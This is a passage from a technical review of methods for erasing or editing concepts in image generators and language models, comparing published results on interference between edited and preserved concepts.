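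| Method | 10 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.9 / 31.4 | 87.7 / 31.4 |
| UCE | 8.5 / 29.5 | 0.0 / 22.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 29.3 | 0.0 / 21.8 |
| MACE | 78.5 / 31.0 | 78.9 / 31.2 |
| ScaPre | 0.8 / 30.4 | 3.9 / 29.4 |

UCE erased too little with 50 celebrities, but with 50 objects it erased them all and removed much of the model's ability to follow a caption. MACE erased the 50 celebrities well but left most of the objects in place.

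A faulty installation of MACE is an unlikely explanation, because MACE worked well in the same study when the targets were fifty artists. MACE and UCE removed the artists' styles about equally (CLIP scores for the erased styles fell from 31.3 to 27.3 with MACE and 27.0 with UCE), and MACE did far less damage to ordinary images (FID of 13.9, compared with 43.7 for UCE). MACE can also erase single objects. When Sun and colleagues used it to do so, the classifier recognised the erased objects in only 8% of images on average. The difficulty may be erasing many objects together, or using settings that don't suit them.

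The scores for UCE also vary between studies of the same task. For fifty artists, Gandikota and colleagues report a CLIP score of 31.2 on ordinary captions, with 950 other artists on the preservation list, while Deng and colleagues report 28.2. A different preservation list could easily explain the gap. Comparisons of erasure methods should state what each method had to preserve, since this may matter as much as the method itself.

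ScaPre tries to limit conflicts by penalising directions that many target concepts share and by concentrating the changes on the matrix outputs most closely tied to the targets. It identifies these outputs by estimating how well each one distinguishes target prompts from neutral ones. A last step pulls the matrix back towards the original.

The equation at the centre of the method raises a question, though. With W for the new matrix, it is

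BW + WA = V\*C_Eᵀ,

where A contains the penalty on shared directions, B contains the estimates for the outputs, C_E holds the concepts to erase and V\* their new values. Deng and colleagues write that V\* is often zero, for complete forgetting. The equation has only one solution, and with V\* = 0 that solution is W = 0, a matrix that forgets everything. The good results must therefore depend on details that this equation leaves out.

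Their most demanding test used five groups of similar-looking concepts, such as dog breeds. In each group, they erased two concepts and checked the other three.

| Method | Erased concepts recognised, % | Look-alikes recognised, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| MACE | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| ScaPre | 5.8 | 76.3 |

UCE and MACE each had almost the same effect on the look-alikes as on the targets, though MACE hardly affected either group. ScaPre separated them, but the look-alikes still lost about 10 points. Testing the argument for joint editing requires this kind of comparison, because the concepts to preserve are those most likely to overlap with the targets. A fair comparison should also put the look-alikes on UCE's preservation list, because otherwise its formula has no information about which nearby concepts should stay.

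### Separate adapters with a shared penalty

Most of these methods find the target values or adapters separately and combine them with a formula. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) trains the adapters side by side. Each concept has its own adapter, trained to remove that concept from the later steps of image generation while leaving images from unrelated prompts unchanged. A prompt about one erased concept changes only that concept's adapter.

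TRACE links the adapters through prompts that name two erased concepts, such as "a cat and a dog sitting together". With all the adapters active, it penalises any sign of either concept in the image. Carter found that without this shared penalty, one of the two concepts still appeared for about 10% of such prompts. The penalty prevents one erasure from undoing another. A separate term for unrelated prompts protects the concepts that should stay.

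Carter measured erasure and preservation of ten objects with a combined score, in which 100 would be perfect:

| Version | Combined score for objects | Images with nudity, % | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.6 | 2 | 18.0 |
| Without the shared penalty | 83.0 | 4 | 18.1 |
| One set of weights instead of separate adapters | 80.4 | 3 | 19.2 |

The version with one set of weights learned the concepts one after another, so the last row reflects changes in both the adapters and the order of training. The shared penalty is a cleaner comparison, and it accounts for 2.6 points. The adapters also don't stay separate, because TRACE merges all of them into the model at the end, and every prompt then passes through every adapter's changes.

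The evidence for TRACE has other weaknesses. The preprint mentions tests with up to 50 concepts but gives no scores for them, and several references to its own theorems and equations are broken. The preprint reports a combined score of 79.3 for MACE on the same objects, but TRACE also differs from MACE in its training loss and in which steps of image generation it changes, so the gap of 6.3 points doesn't show that training adapters side by side is better than merging them afterwards.

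## Can a model be trained so that its concepts are separate from the start?

Steering vectors and weight edits have to work around the overlap between concepts that training left in the model. Training the model differently could remove this overlap, so simple edits would need no correction. Orthogonality penalties on steering vectors can't remove it, because they don't change the model's readouts.

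### Choosing a concept's direction in advance

Sparse Concept Anchoring, which Fraser and Wielopolski released in December 2025 and later published at an ICLR workshop, fixes a concept's direction before training starts. They tested it on small autoencoders that take in a colour, as amounts of red, green and blue, and rebuild it after passing it through a layer of four or five neurons. Training combines four things:

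1. The network scales every activation in that layer to length 1, so that only its direction carries information.
2. A separation term pushes activations apart. For each pair in a batch, it adds their cosine raised to the power 100, which is 0.37 for a cosine of 0.99 but only 0.00003 for a cosine of 0.9. It therefore affects little besides near-duplicates.
3. An anchor term applies only to examples labelled "red". It adds 1 minus the cosine between the activation and the chosen direction, here the first axis.
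4. The main loss is the error in the rebuilt colour.

Only the other loss terms constrain where unlabelled colours are placed. For a concept that needs a plane, a different term penalises the part of the activation outside that plane. Fraser and Wielopolski used this term to keep vivid colours in the first two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel.

Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) carried the "red" label, partly because few colours are red. Labels were assigned at random, with a probability of 8% for pure red and 0.8% for an orange with half as much green as red. The samples were also repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour came up nearly 190 times. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a concept like deception would need in varied text.

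Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. While the model runs, suppression subtracts the part of the activation that points towards red. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights into and out of the first neuron. The table shows how much each edit increased the squared error, which was 0.00 for every colour before the edits.

| Colour | Red anchored: suppression | Red anchored: ablation | Red anchored and isolated: suppression | Red anchored and isolated: ablation |
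|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, a model that always answered mid-grey would have an error of 0.25 on pure red, and one that answered with a random colour would average 0.33. The edits therefore removed red almost completely.

Cyan is the opposite of red, and the model had represented it at the other end of the same axis. The anchor term places red at one end but doesn't stop the model from using the other, so deleting the axis deleted both colours. Suppression left cyan intact only because it doesn't change activations that point away from red, whereas an ordinary projection would have damaged cyan too.

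To make ablation selective, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that push all colours off the red axis and away from its negative end. These terms are strong early in training, which clears the axis, then fade while the anchor term pulls red into the empty space. The isolated version also had a fifth neuron in the layer.

Colours close to red still change when red is suppressed. The error grew with the square of a colour's similarity to red (R² = 0.99). A vivid orange 30 degrees from red on the colour wheel scores 0.67 on Fraser and Wielopolski's similarity scale, so its error should be about 44% of red's. They count this as success because orange is partly red, and they chose which trained model to report by how well its errors followed this pattern. Someone who wanted to remove red but keep orange would consider the change to orange interference.

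Anchoring did not visibly hurt the model on this easy task, but it was hard to tune. No fixed weighting of the terms worked, so Fraser and Wielopolski adjusted the weights by hand during training. The results above are from the best of 60 runs. Across all 60, R² averaged 0.95 for suppression and 0.86 for ablation, and varied much more for ablation.

Nobody knows yet whether the method works in a transformer, where the residual stream could carry a concept around the anchored layer and attention could bring it back from other tokens. Fraser and Wielopolski never gave two overlapping colours, such as red and orange, separate anchors, which would be the most direct test of the argument for training overlapping concepts together. Removal meant to be permanent may not last, since retraining can restore deleted concepts.

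### One axis per concept

Huang, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Expansion*, train several concepts together and give each one its own axis. They start from a common problem in training one network for several tasks, which is that the tasks' losses pull the shared activations in conflicting directions. Their solution, orthogonal pooling, repeats these steps in every pass through the training data:

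1. Compute the activations for a large set of images, along with their mean μ and their covariance matrix.
2. Find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and assign one to each concept. These directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.
3. For a concept with axis v, project the activation f onto that axis, which gives vvᵀ(f − μ), and calculate the concept's loss from this projection alone.
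4. Add up the losses for all the concepts and update the network.

A matching step keeps each concept on the same axis from one pass to the next. The axis a concept gets at the start matters little, because training moves the concept's information onto it. Once the network stabilizes, Huang, Vo and colleagues freeze it and train a linear decoder for each concept.

Each decoder receives only its own projection, so moving an activation along one axis can't change what the other decoders produce. This is the toy layer with its readouts forced to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The guarantee doesn't extend to a language model, because later layers receive the whole activation and could mix the concepts again.

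The main test used about 30,000 rendered images of 3D objects, with five concepts: three viewing angles, the object's category and the specific 3D model. One version used a ranking loss for all five concepts. The other used ranking for the angles and clustering for the category and 3D model. The comparison included IMTL and Nash-MTL, two methods that adjust conflicting gradients during training.

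| Losses | Method | Rank correlation for horizontal angle | Category accuracy, % | 3D model accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | Sum of losses | 0.41 | 28 | 37 |
| Ranking only | IMTL | 0.31 | 92 | 79 |
| Ranking only | Orthogonal pooling | 0.95 | 99 | 97 |
| Ranking and clustering | Sum of losses | 0.01 | 99 | 99 |
| Ranking and clustering | Nash-MTL | 0.45 | 99 | 99 |
| Ranking and clustering | Orthogonal pooling | 0.95 | 98 | 94 |

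Orthogonal pooling organised the viewing angles far better. With the clustering loss, it lowered accuracy by one point on the category and five on the 3D model. On two other datasets, of gaze directions and rotated digits, accuracy fell by at most one point.

Huang, Vo and colleagues also compared learning the concepts jointly and in sequence. They trained a network on three concepts, then added the other two on new perpendicular axes, with a penalty for changing the first three. Category accuracy was 94%, compared with 99% when the network learned all five together, and accuracy on the 3D model was 87%, compared with 97%. These results favour joint training, even over a sequential method that protects earlier concepts. However, they measure how well the network learned the concepts, not how cleanly the concepts can be edited.

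Their test of concept arithmetic doesn't measure clean editing either. It adds the difference between two images' labels to the first image's labels, then uses the sum to rebuild the second image's activation. The first image's labels cancel out, so the test measures only how well the second image's five labels can rebuild its activation. The cosine similarity of 0.95 suggests that the activations contain little besides the five concepts. That is fine for this task, but a language model has to keep a lot of information that nobody has named.

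Huang, Vo and colleagues tested whether perpendicular axes can represent related concepts by listing each concept twice and giving the copies their own axes. Accuracy on the original category and 3D model didn't fall, and the two axes for the horizontal angle had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.85 with that angle. But coordinates along eigenvectors are uncorrelated over the data that defines them, so two of them shouldn't both follow the same angle so closely. The axes in this test may no longer have been exact eigenvectors.

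Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, has a similar restriction. It replaces a normalisation layer in an image classifier with one that removes all correlation between the coordinates, then rotates them so that each chosen axis lines up with example images of a concept. According to Fraser and Wielopolski, it needs a set of examples for each concept but doesn't reduce the classifier's performance.

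But if two concepts have a correlation of 0.6 in the data, two uncorrelated axes can't match both exactly. The best compromise that treats both concepts equally gives each axis a correlation of 0.95 with its own concept and 0.32 with the other. Concepts that usually occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones in celebrity photos, are therefore the hardest to separate this way.

### Reserving part of the network

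Another approach controls which weights learn from which examples. Cloud and co-workers introduced gradient routing in 2024, which masks the updates during training so that labelled examples change only a chosen part of the network. In one experiment, they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 used one half of the encoding and 5 to 9 used the other. A new decoder given only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4.

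Like the isolated version of anchoring, gradient routing lets you remove a capability by deleting a known part of the network, and it works with incomplete labels. It acts on the weight updates, whereas anchoring acts directly on the activations. A likely drawback is that masked updates can stop the rest of the network from learning useful things from the same examples, which would matter most for concepts that have a lot in common.

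An early forum proposal goes further and would reserve a slice of every weight matrix for each named concept. A smaller model would list the concepts in each training example, and the network would use and update only the neurons reserved for those concepts. The proposal suggests trying this on chess before language, but includes no experiments.

Editing one concept's slice could still affect another concept. When an example contains both anger and fear, the network would also use and train the weights that connect their slices, so an edit to the anger neurons could affect the fear neurons through those weights. The proposal also divides a layer's input by the number of concepts present, so adding an unrelated concept to a text would weaken the signal from all the others.

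### Gathering a concept into a linear subspace

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the text a language model learns from instead of penalising its activations. Their method, Concept Concentration, later appeared at ICML 2026 in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*. They want to remove the concept of harmfulness. A successful edit should make the model refuse harmful requests, even those disguised by a jailbreak prompt, without reducing its ability in maths and coding.

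One argument is that a concept can be removed cleanly if it is linear, but not in general. The linear case relies on the result behind LEACE, which is that removing all covariance between the activations and a concept hides it from every linear detector, though other detectors may still find it. Suppose two neurons each have a random value of +1 or −1, and the concept is whether the values match. Neither neuron has any covariance with the concept, so linear erasure changes nothing, but multiplying the two values reveals the concept every time. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) raises the same objection to linear methods.

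Yang and colleagues' theorem for the nonlinear case is too strong as worded. They state that the smallest edit that makes the activations completely independent of the concept replaces every activation with the average, which erases everything else too. But suppose one neuron holds the concept and another holds something unrelated, each with a random value of +1 or −1. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the concept completely and moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 1, while replacing both neurons with their averages moves them by 2.

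A concept can therefore be removed cleanly when the rest of the information is independent of it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) assumes that part of the activation is independent of the concept, though it calls nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also uses such a part for steering, by decoding it with a new value for the concept. When two concepts depend on each other, fully removing one necessarily removes some information about the other.

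Concept Concentration is a training method meant to make the linear case apply. GPT-4o rewrites the refusals in the training data so that each one reasons about the request, lists the concepts in it, and checks whether any are unsafe before giving the answer. The model learns to name the concepts and respond in a single task. Yang and colleagues expect this training to gather harmfulness into a linear subspace.

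The proof uses a simplified model with one output for detecting harmfulness and another for deciding whether to refuse. After training, the covariance between the activations and the harmfulness label lies along the detector's direction. But the covariance with a yes-or-no label is a single vector in any model, so this result doesn't rule out nonlinear traces of the concept elsewhere.

They tested the rewritten data with two kinds of trained edit. ReFT learns a change within a subspace of the hidden state, and LoFiT learns vectors to add to the outputs of attention heads. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak and five maths and coding tests, were:

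| Edit | Training responses | Successful jailbreaks, % | Maths and coding score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | Ordinary | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| ReFT | Rewritten | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| LoFiT | Ordinary | 44.9 | 43.6 |
| LoFiT | Rewritten | 10.4 | 44.3 |

The rewritten responses made both edits much more effective without lowering maths and coding scores. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they also reduced refusals of safe requests from 32.8% to 21.2%.

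The improvement may not come from a change in the activation space. A model trained this way writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could prevent jailbreaks by itself. LoFiT trained on SRG, another dataset with written reasoning, let through 17.1% of jailbreaks, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement. Replacing the specific concepts with one generic phrase made all six kinds of jailbreak more successful, so naming the concepts does help, but that benefit could also come from the written text.

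The direct evidence that the new training changes the activations is a plot in which harmful and helpful prompts separate more clearly afterward. A better test would apply the same linear erasure to a model trained on ordinary responses and one trained on rewritten responses, then compare the two without letting either write out its reasoning.

### Extra information in concept neurons

Concept bottleneck models seem to be a counterexample to the idea that joint training makes concepts easier to edit. In the Alignment Forum experiment mentioned earlier, a network predicts 109 features of a bird, such as its wing pattern, then uses those predictions to choose among 200 species. The network identified about 70% of birds correctly when the two stages were trained jointly, and about 40% when they were trained in sequence. But when the experimenter replaced all the predicted features with human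 labels, accuracy fell to about 15% after joint training and 30% after training in sequence.

This doesn't contradict the argument for training concepts together. "Joint" here refers to training the two stages together, and both versions learned all 109 features together.

The result is still a warning that correcting a feature can destroy other information the model uses. Suppose a neuron for "spotted wings" has the value 0.8 for one spotted species and 0.9 for another. Both values mean "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. Setting the neuron to 1 for both corrects the feature as a person understands it but erases this extra information. In the experiment, most of the extra information went into features that hardly vary between birds, whose neurons had the most room for it.

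Any method that trains named concepts along with a model's main task, including anchoring, creates the same incentive. A detector could find a concept where the training put it even if the model also used that direction for something else. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal this, so developers have to test the edits directly.

### Language models with built-in concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies this approach at a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model developed by Guide Labs. The company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The model has a concept module between its last transformer layer and the step that produces token scores. Each concept adds its own contribution to those scores.

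The module's position prevents one kind of interference, because no later layer can mix the concepts again before the model chooses a token. Two concepts that make the same words more likely can still interfere, since raising one also makes the other's words more likely. The model has a separate place for information that no named concept covers, which may weaken the incentive seen in the bird experiment.

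Guide Labs reports that the concept module accounts for only 4% of the model's parameters, and that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller models trained over a thousandfold range of compute, the penalty for adding concepts didn't grow with scale, and named and unnamed information became easier to separate. These are the developer's own measurements, and they don't show whether two named concepts, such as anger and fear, became easier to edit independently.

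A fixed library also can't cover a concept that someone thinks of after training. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tests this case with MANCELLE-3B, a model prepared for steering during pretraining. The evaluation pairs each of 100 concepts, all absent from every stage of the model's training, with ten unrelated instructions. A reply has to both express the concept and follow the instruction. The competing steering vectors and small weight changes are trained on 144 examples per concept. The same language model writes these examples and later judges the replies, which could favour the competing methods. A reply can meet both requirements and still change in other ways, so measuring interference would also require scoring each reply for unrequested concepts.

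## Which concepts must be trained together, and which effects should an edit have?

A joint objective protects only the concepts it includes. In the toy layer with three concepts, correcting an edit for concept 2 did more harm than good, because the correction lowered the third concept, which it didn't account for. Including every concept isn't possible, because nobody has a complete list and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of concepts. An editor therefore needs a way to predict which concepts will disturb each other.

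### Predicting which concepts interfere

Counting shared neurons is the method that takes the least work. Ernst and colleagues compared their edits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons two edits share by the number that appear in either. The index tended to be higher for concepts with related meanings, but they didn't test whether those edits disturbed each other more. The index also needs a baseline, because two of their 256-neuron edits that shared only the 81 common neurons described earlier would score 81/431, or 0.19, even if the two concepts had nothing in common.

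When measuring overlap, it also matters which neurons one counts. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on four domains, including maths, question answering and creative writing. Training on different domains changed mostly different neurons, but the model used many of the same neurons across domains. For the 10% most active neurons in each layer, the Jaccard index was 0.515 between maths and question answering, and below 0.3 between creative writing and each other domain. Later training on question answering also damaged maths more than later training on the other domains did. Overlap among the neurons in use therefore matched the damage better than overlap among the changed neurons. However, this comparison covers only six pairs of domains, and each domain is much broader than a concept.

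The cosine between two directions leaves out how often the concepts occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two sparse-autoencoder features as

I = ρ × π × M,

where ρ is the cosine, π is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Suppose every active feature has strength 5. Two features with a cosine of 0.6 that are active together on 1% of inputs score 0.6 × 0.01 × 25 = 0.15. Two features with a cosine of only 0.1 that are active together half the time score 1.25.

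This formula describes how features combine in an autoencoder's reconstruction, not what an edit does. Adding u1 to every text raises the readout of concept 2 by 0.6, even in texts that contain neither concept. Co-occurrence should matter more for gated edits, such as MAT-Steer's, which act mainly where their target is present.

The cosine between two concept vectors is also the same in both directions, but interference often isn't. In the steering experiment, the sycophancy vector lowered warmth sharply, while the warmth vector hardly changed sycophancy.

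Related meaning is another possible guide to which concepts to train together. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that models learned a concept less well when they trained on closely related concepts at the same time. The gap between the least and most related groups was 18.5 percentage points. In a controlled comparison without shared words, relatedness alone accounted for about 60% of that gap. Shared answer words helped slightly, which suggests that overlap in word forms is less of a concern than overlap in meaning. Putting related concepts in the same training data therefore doesn't stop them from interfering with each other. But the study compares related groups with unrelated ones, so it doesn't show that related concepts would be learned better if trained separately.

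#### Overlapping regions

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, predict interference in image generators from the regions that concepts occupy in activation space. They average each prompt's activations at one cross-attention layer, halfway through generation, and measure overlap as the share of a concept's activations that lie close to a neighbouring concept's. "Close" means within the typical distance between the concept's own activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the overlap is 0.27 for "castle", 0.81 for "horse" and 0.89 for "dog".

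Under certain assumptions, they prove that erasing a concept must cause damage of at least

κ(1 − ε)/L.

Here κ is the overlap, ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and L limits how sharply a concept's probability can change with the activations. Damage is the average distance that the activations for other concepts move. If the bound holds, adding the neighbours to a joint objective can reduce the damage, but not below this minimum.

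None of the 13 methods tested combined strong erasure with good preservation. With STEREO, indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack" brought the target back only 3.5% of the time, but the preservation score for neighbouring concepts was 18.0. SEOT scored 85.1 on preservation, but the target came back 24.5% of the time. STEREO's preservation score fell as overlap rose, from 32.0 for "castle" to 1.8 for "dog".

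I doubt this settles the matter, because the proof assumes that the edit must move every activation in the target's region, including those from a prompt about a donkey. An edit that recognised the donkey from information elsewhere in the network could leave the donkey unchanged. The choice of neighbours is also a problem, because those of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", which a model that has forgotten dogs shouldn't be able to draw. For "horse", mares alone produce an overlap of 0.78, nearly the full 0.81. Some of the apparent damage may therefore be successful erasure.

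The horse example suggests that a few close neighbours account for most of the overlap, so a short protection list may be enough. But an editor can't choose those neighbours from text vectors alone. In the FLUX image generator, Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between the text vectors of the concepts they tested, yet erasing a concept still damaged its neighbours.

#### Measured effects

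The most direct way to find which concepts must be trained together is to measure how each edit affects other concepts, which can reveal unexpected pairs. In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) erased five kinds of object one at a time and checked how often a detector still found each of the five. Erasing "tench", a freshwater fish, lowered detection of churches and cassette players by 11 points each, while erasing "church" lowered detection of tench by only 3.

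Wei and colleagues suggest that the edit also suppressed shared visual features, such as repetitive textures. However, nearly all the figures in their table are multiples of 1/36, so each class probably had 36 images, and a drop of 11 points would be only four images. A practical approach would be to pick likely candidates by meaning and active neurons, add some unrelated concepts as a check, and measure the effects on enough examples to trust them.

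### How two methods group concepts

*ACE* (Carter, 2025) groups concepts mainly by meaning. It gives each concept to be erased from an image generator its own gate, a vector that reduces the influence of the concept's words in cross-attention. A formula sets the gate, and a short round of fine-tuning refines it. As in TRACE, some training prompts pair two erased concepts. Others pair an erased concept with an allowed one, so that a model that has had cats erased still draws the bird when prompted with "a cat and a bird".

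Carter recommends tuning up to about 20 concepts together and, for 50 or more, dividing them into groups with distinct meanings, tuning each group separately and combining the gates. Overlapping concepts, such as "car" and "truck", count as one concept unless the training prompts cover their combination. Merging them makes sense when both should be removed, but not when an editor wants to remove cars and keep trucks, which is Carter's own example of a precise edit.

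The evidence for these rules is thin. The main experiments tuned concepts one at a time, and the preprint gives no separate scores for sets of 20 or for groups. With 100 celebrities, Carter reports that joint and sequential tuning gave similar results, though joint tuning was 30% faster and used more memory. The similar results are unsurprising because each gate acts on its own concept's words and rarely affects the others. We can therefore infer little from this comparison about edits that change shared directions.

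HOSE restricts weight changes to directions that the text vectors of preserved concepts hardly use, as SPEED does, and allows larger changes in deeper layers. Wei and colleagues removed nudity and violence together, but mainly tested single concepts. They expect unrelated concepts to overlap little in such a high-dimensional space, so one joint edit can remove several. They concede that this may work less well for related concepts, which most need joint training.

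*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) gives an example of related targets competing. Its method, CARE, erased Snoopy more completely than the earlier AdaVD and protected Mickey Mouse better. When both characters were targets, CARE still erased Snoopy more completely (a CLIP score of 19.45 versus 20.29, where lower is better) but Mickey less completely (22.55 versus 19.93). A joint edit therefore needs a separate score for each target and each concept it should preserve.

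### Concepts that nobody listed

An objective that only rewards erasure isn't enough, because replacing every activation with the same constant erases the concept perfectly (*MUtE*, 2026). If the editor can't list what to preserve, the objective has to define it in some other way.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* requires the edited activation to be statistically independent of the target concept. It also requires that a decoder be able to rebuild the original activation from the edited activation and the concept's original value. Replacing every activation with the same constant would meet the first requirement but not the second, because the concept's value alone is not enough to rebuild the original.

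Passing the test doesn't guarantee that other concepts stay readable. Suppose an activation holds two concepts, each equally often +1 or −1, and they agree 80% of the time. An edit could erase the first by storing only whether the two agree. This is independent of the first concept, and a decoder given the first concept can recover the second. But the edited activation alone gives no information about the second concept, so the rest of the model can't use that concept.

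MANCE, from Avitan and colleagues, tries to preserve unlisted concepts by keeping edits close to natural activations. For each activation, one round of the method has four steps:

1. Use a nonlinear detector for the target concept to find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest activations from natural inputs and the main directions along which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the detector's direction that lies along those natural directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
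4. Reduce the activation's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The method runs for 60 rounds and retrains the detector every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions along which the spread of activations differs most between the concept's two values. LEACE guarantees that linear detectors can't find the concept, but MANCE doesn't guarantee that the concept is completely erased or that other concepts are unharmed.

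Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. For text, they erased sycophancy, gender and safety from the activations of 13 language models. They measured how much better a new detector could predict the erased concept than someone who always guessed the most common label. Each setting also had a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender, and they set limits on how far its accuracy could fall. The table gives the average advantage in percentage points, with the number of settings (out of 39) in which the method stayed within the limit:

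| Method | Control may fall by 1 point | Control may fall by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the natural directions | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

The natural directions seem to help a great deal, but the version without them also had no limit on step size, which could explain part of the difference.

The image tests are more relevant to overlapping concepts. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes of celebrity photos while monitoring either the five attributes most correlated with it or the five least correlated. MANCE++ stayed within a one-point limit for 39 attributes when the monitored attributes were weakly correlated, but for only 19 when they were strongly correlated. With a three-point limit, the numbers were 40 and 34. The method therefore protects unlisted concepts best when they are only weakly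 correlated with the target.

MANCE also doesn't entirely remove the need for a list of other concepts. For each limit on damage to the control concepts, the reported scores come from the round that erased the most while staying within that limit, so choosing when to stop used the control labels. Avitan and colleagues also measured damage by training new detectors on the edited activations, not by running the rest of the model. A later layer that still decodes the control concept as it did before the edit could lose more than these detectors did. MANCE lets an editor compute one edit without listing other concepts, but it doesn't coordinate several edits with each other.

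### How many concepts can an edit protect?

The number of dimensions limits how many concepts an edit can hold fixed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* illustrates this limit with an example of three concepts in two dimensions. Starting from this limit, the paper tries to explain why the same steering vector works on some texts and fails on others.

A fixed steering vector differs from the change that a particular text needs. If we picture the needed change as a line, the part of the vector that points sideways from it can help or hinder the edit. Which it does depends on its direction around the line, which is why the paper uses a cylinder. The paper argues that an editor can calculate the size of the sideways part but can't reliably tell whether it will help.

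For example, in the earlier layer with three colours in two neurons, one unit of red gives the activation (1, 0). Two units of red plus one each of green and blue give the same activation, so you can't tell from the activation alone which mixture produced it.

In tests on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, removing the sideways part raised the steering strength needed for the concept to appear, but also kept the text coherent for longer. In Gemma, texts that needed similar changes didn't respond at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.03). The hypothesis predicts this, but a noisy measurement would give the same result. The paper describes the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that can't be verified directly.

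Protecting unrelated concepts lengthens an edit less than the two-dimensional example suggests. If readouts point in random directions in a layer with d dimensions, an edit that protects m of them has to be about 1/√(1 − m/d) times as long as one that protects none. With 4,096 dimensions, protecting 400 concepts makes the edit about 5% longer. Protecting 3,000 almost doubles its length, and protecting 4,000 makes it about 6.5 times as long. Protecting related concepts requires a longer edit because their readouts lie closer to the target's.

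HOSE faces a similar trade-off. When Wei and colleagues strictly limited the weight changes in every layer, a detector found 178 exposed body parts in the test images, down from 560 before the edit. A loose limit reduced this to 54 but damaged ordinary images more, raising the FID from 31.3 to 40.3 (lower is better). Their mixture of limits resulted in 116 exposed body parts and an FID of 34.9.

### Effects that should spread

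Some edits must also change other concepts. If an edit moves Paris to Japan but the model still places Paris in Europe, the model contradicts itself. RAVEL's Isolation score nevertheless counts the answer "Asia" as an error, so the MDAS objective rewards the contradiction.

Researchers call these necessary changes ripple effects. In 2023, Cohen and co-workers tested them with about 5,000 edits to facts and found that methods such as ROME and MEMIT often failed to update related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. That year, Zhong and co-workers found that edited models could usually repeat a new fact but mostly failed questions that combined it with another fact, such as who is married to a country's new leader. These results are old and come from models much weaker than current ones, but they show why testing only the edited fact isn't enough.

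Concept erasure has the same requirement, because removing "car" should also remove "automobile". Carter reports that a classifier recognised erased objects in 1.5% of images when the prompt named them, and in about 5% when it used a synonym. For celebrities, leaving indirect descriptions out of the fine-tuning raised recognition from 1.2% to 8%. So a joint objective may need to cover both the effects that should spread and those that shouldn't.

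What to ask of another concept depends on its relationship to the target:

| Relationship | Example | What the other concept should do |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed by the target | Country and continent | Change when the new value requires it |
| Correlated in the data | Gender and profession | Keep the value that the text supports |
| Unrelated but sharing neurons | French and anger | Stay the same on every text |

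Entailment usually works in one direction. Erasing "dog" should remove labradors, but erasing "labrador" should leave other dogs alone. Changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent, while changing it to Germany shouldn't. Changing its continent to Asia rules out France but doesn't determine the new country. A symmetric penalty on overlap can't express any of these rules, so the training objective must include examples with the correct answer for each case.

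Training examples for correlated concepts have to break the usual pattern. If nearly all the nurses in the data are women, the objective barely penalizes an edit that changes gender and profession together. The editor should also distinguish information given in the text from the model's inferences. If a biography identifies someone as a nurse, changing the person's gender should leave the profession unchanged, but if it gives no profession, requiring the model to keep its original prediction could preserve a stereotype. Because the concepts are correlated, erasing gender completely necessarily removes some information about profession, so the objective should limit that loss rather than require it to be zero.

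Unrelated concepts are the simplest case, since editing one should not change the others at all. But we can't tell from shared neurons or cosine similarity whether an overlap is incidental. Costa and Tolooshams cite work that separates incidental overlap from overlap that reflects real relationships in the data. Removing the second kind could make a model less consistent.

Counterexamples can help an editor decide which case applies. Geneva and Zurich are in the same country but have different main languages, so a city's country doesn't entail its language. Even the link between country and continent has exceptions, such as Cayenne, which is in France and in South America.
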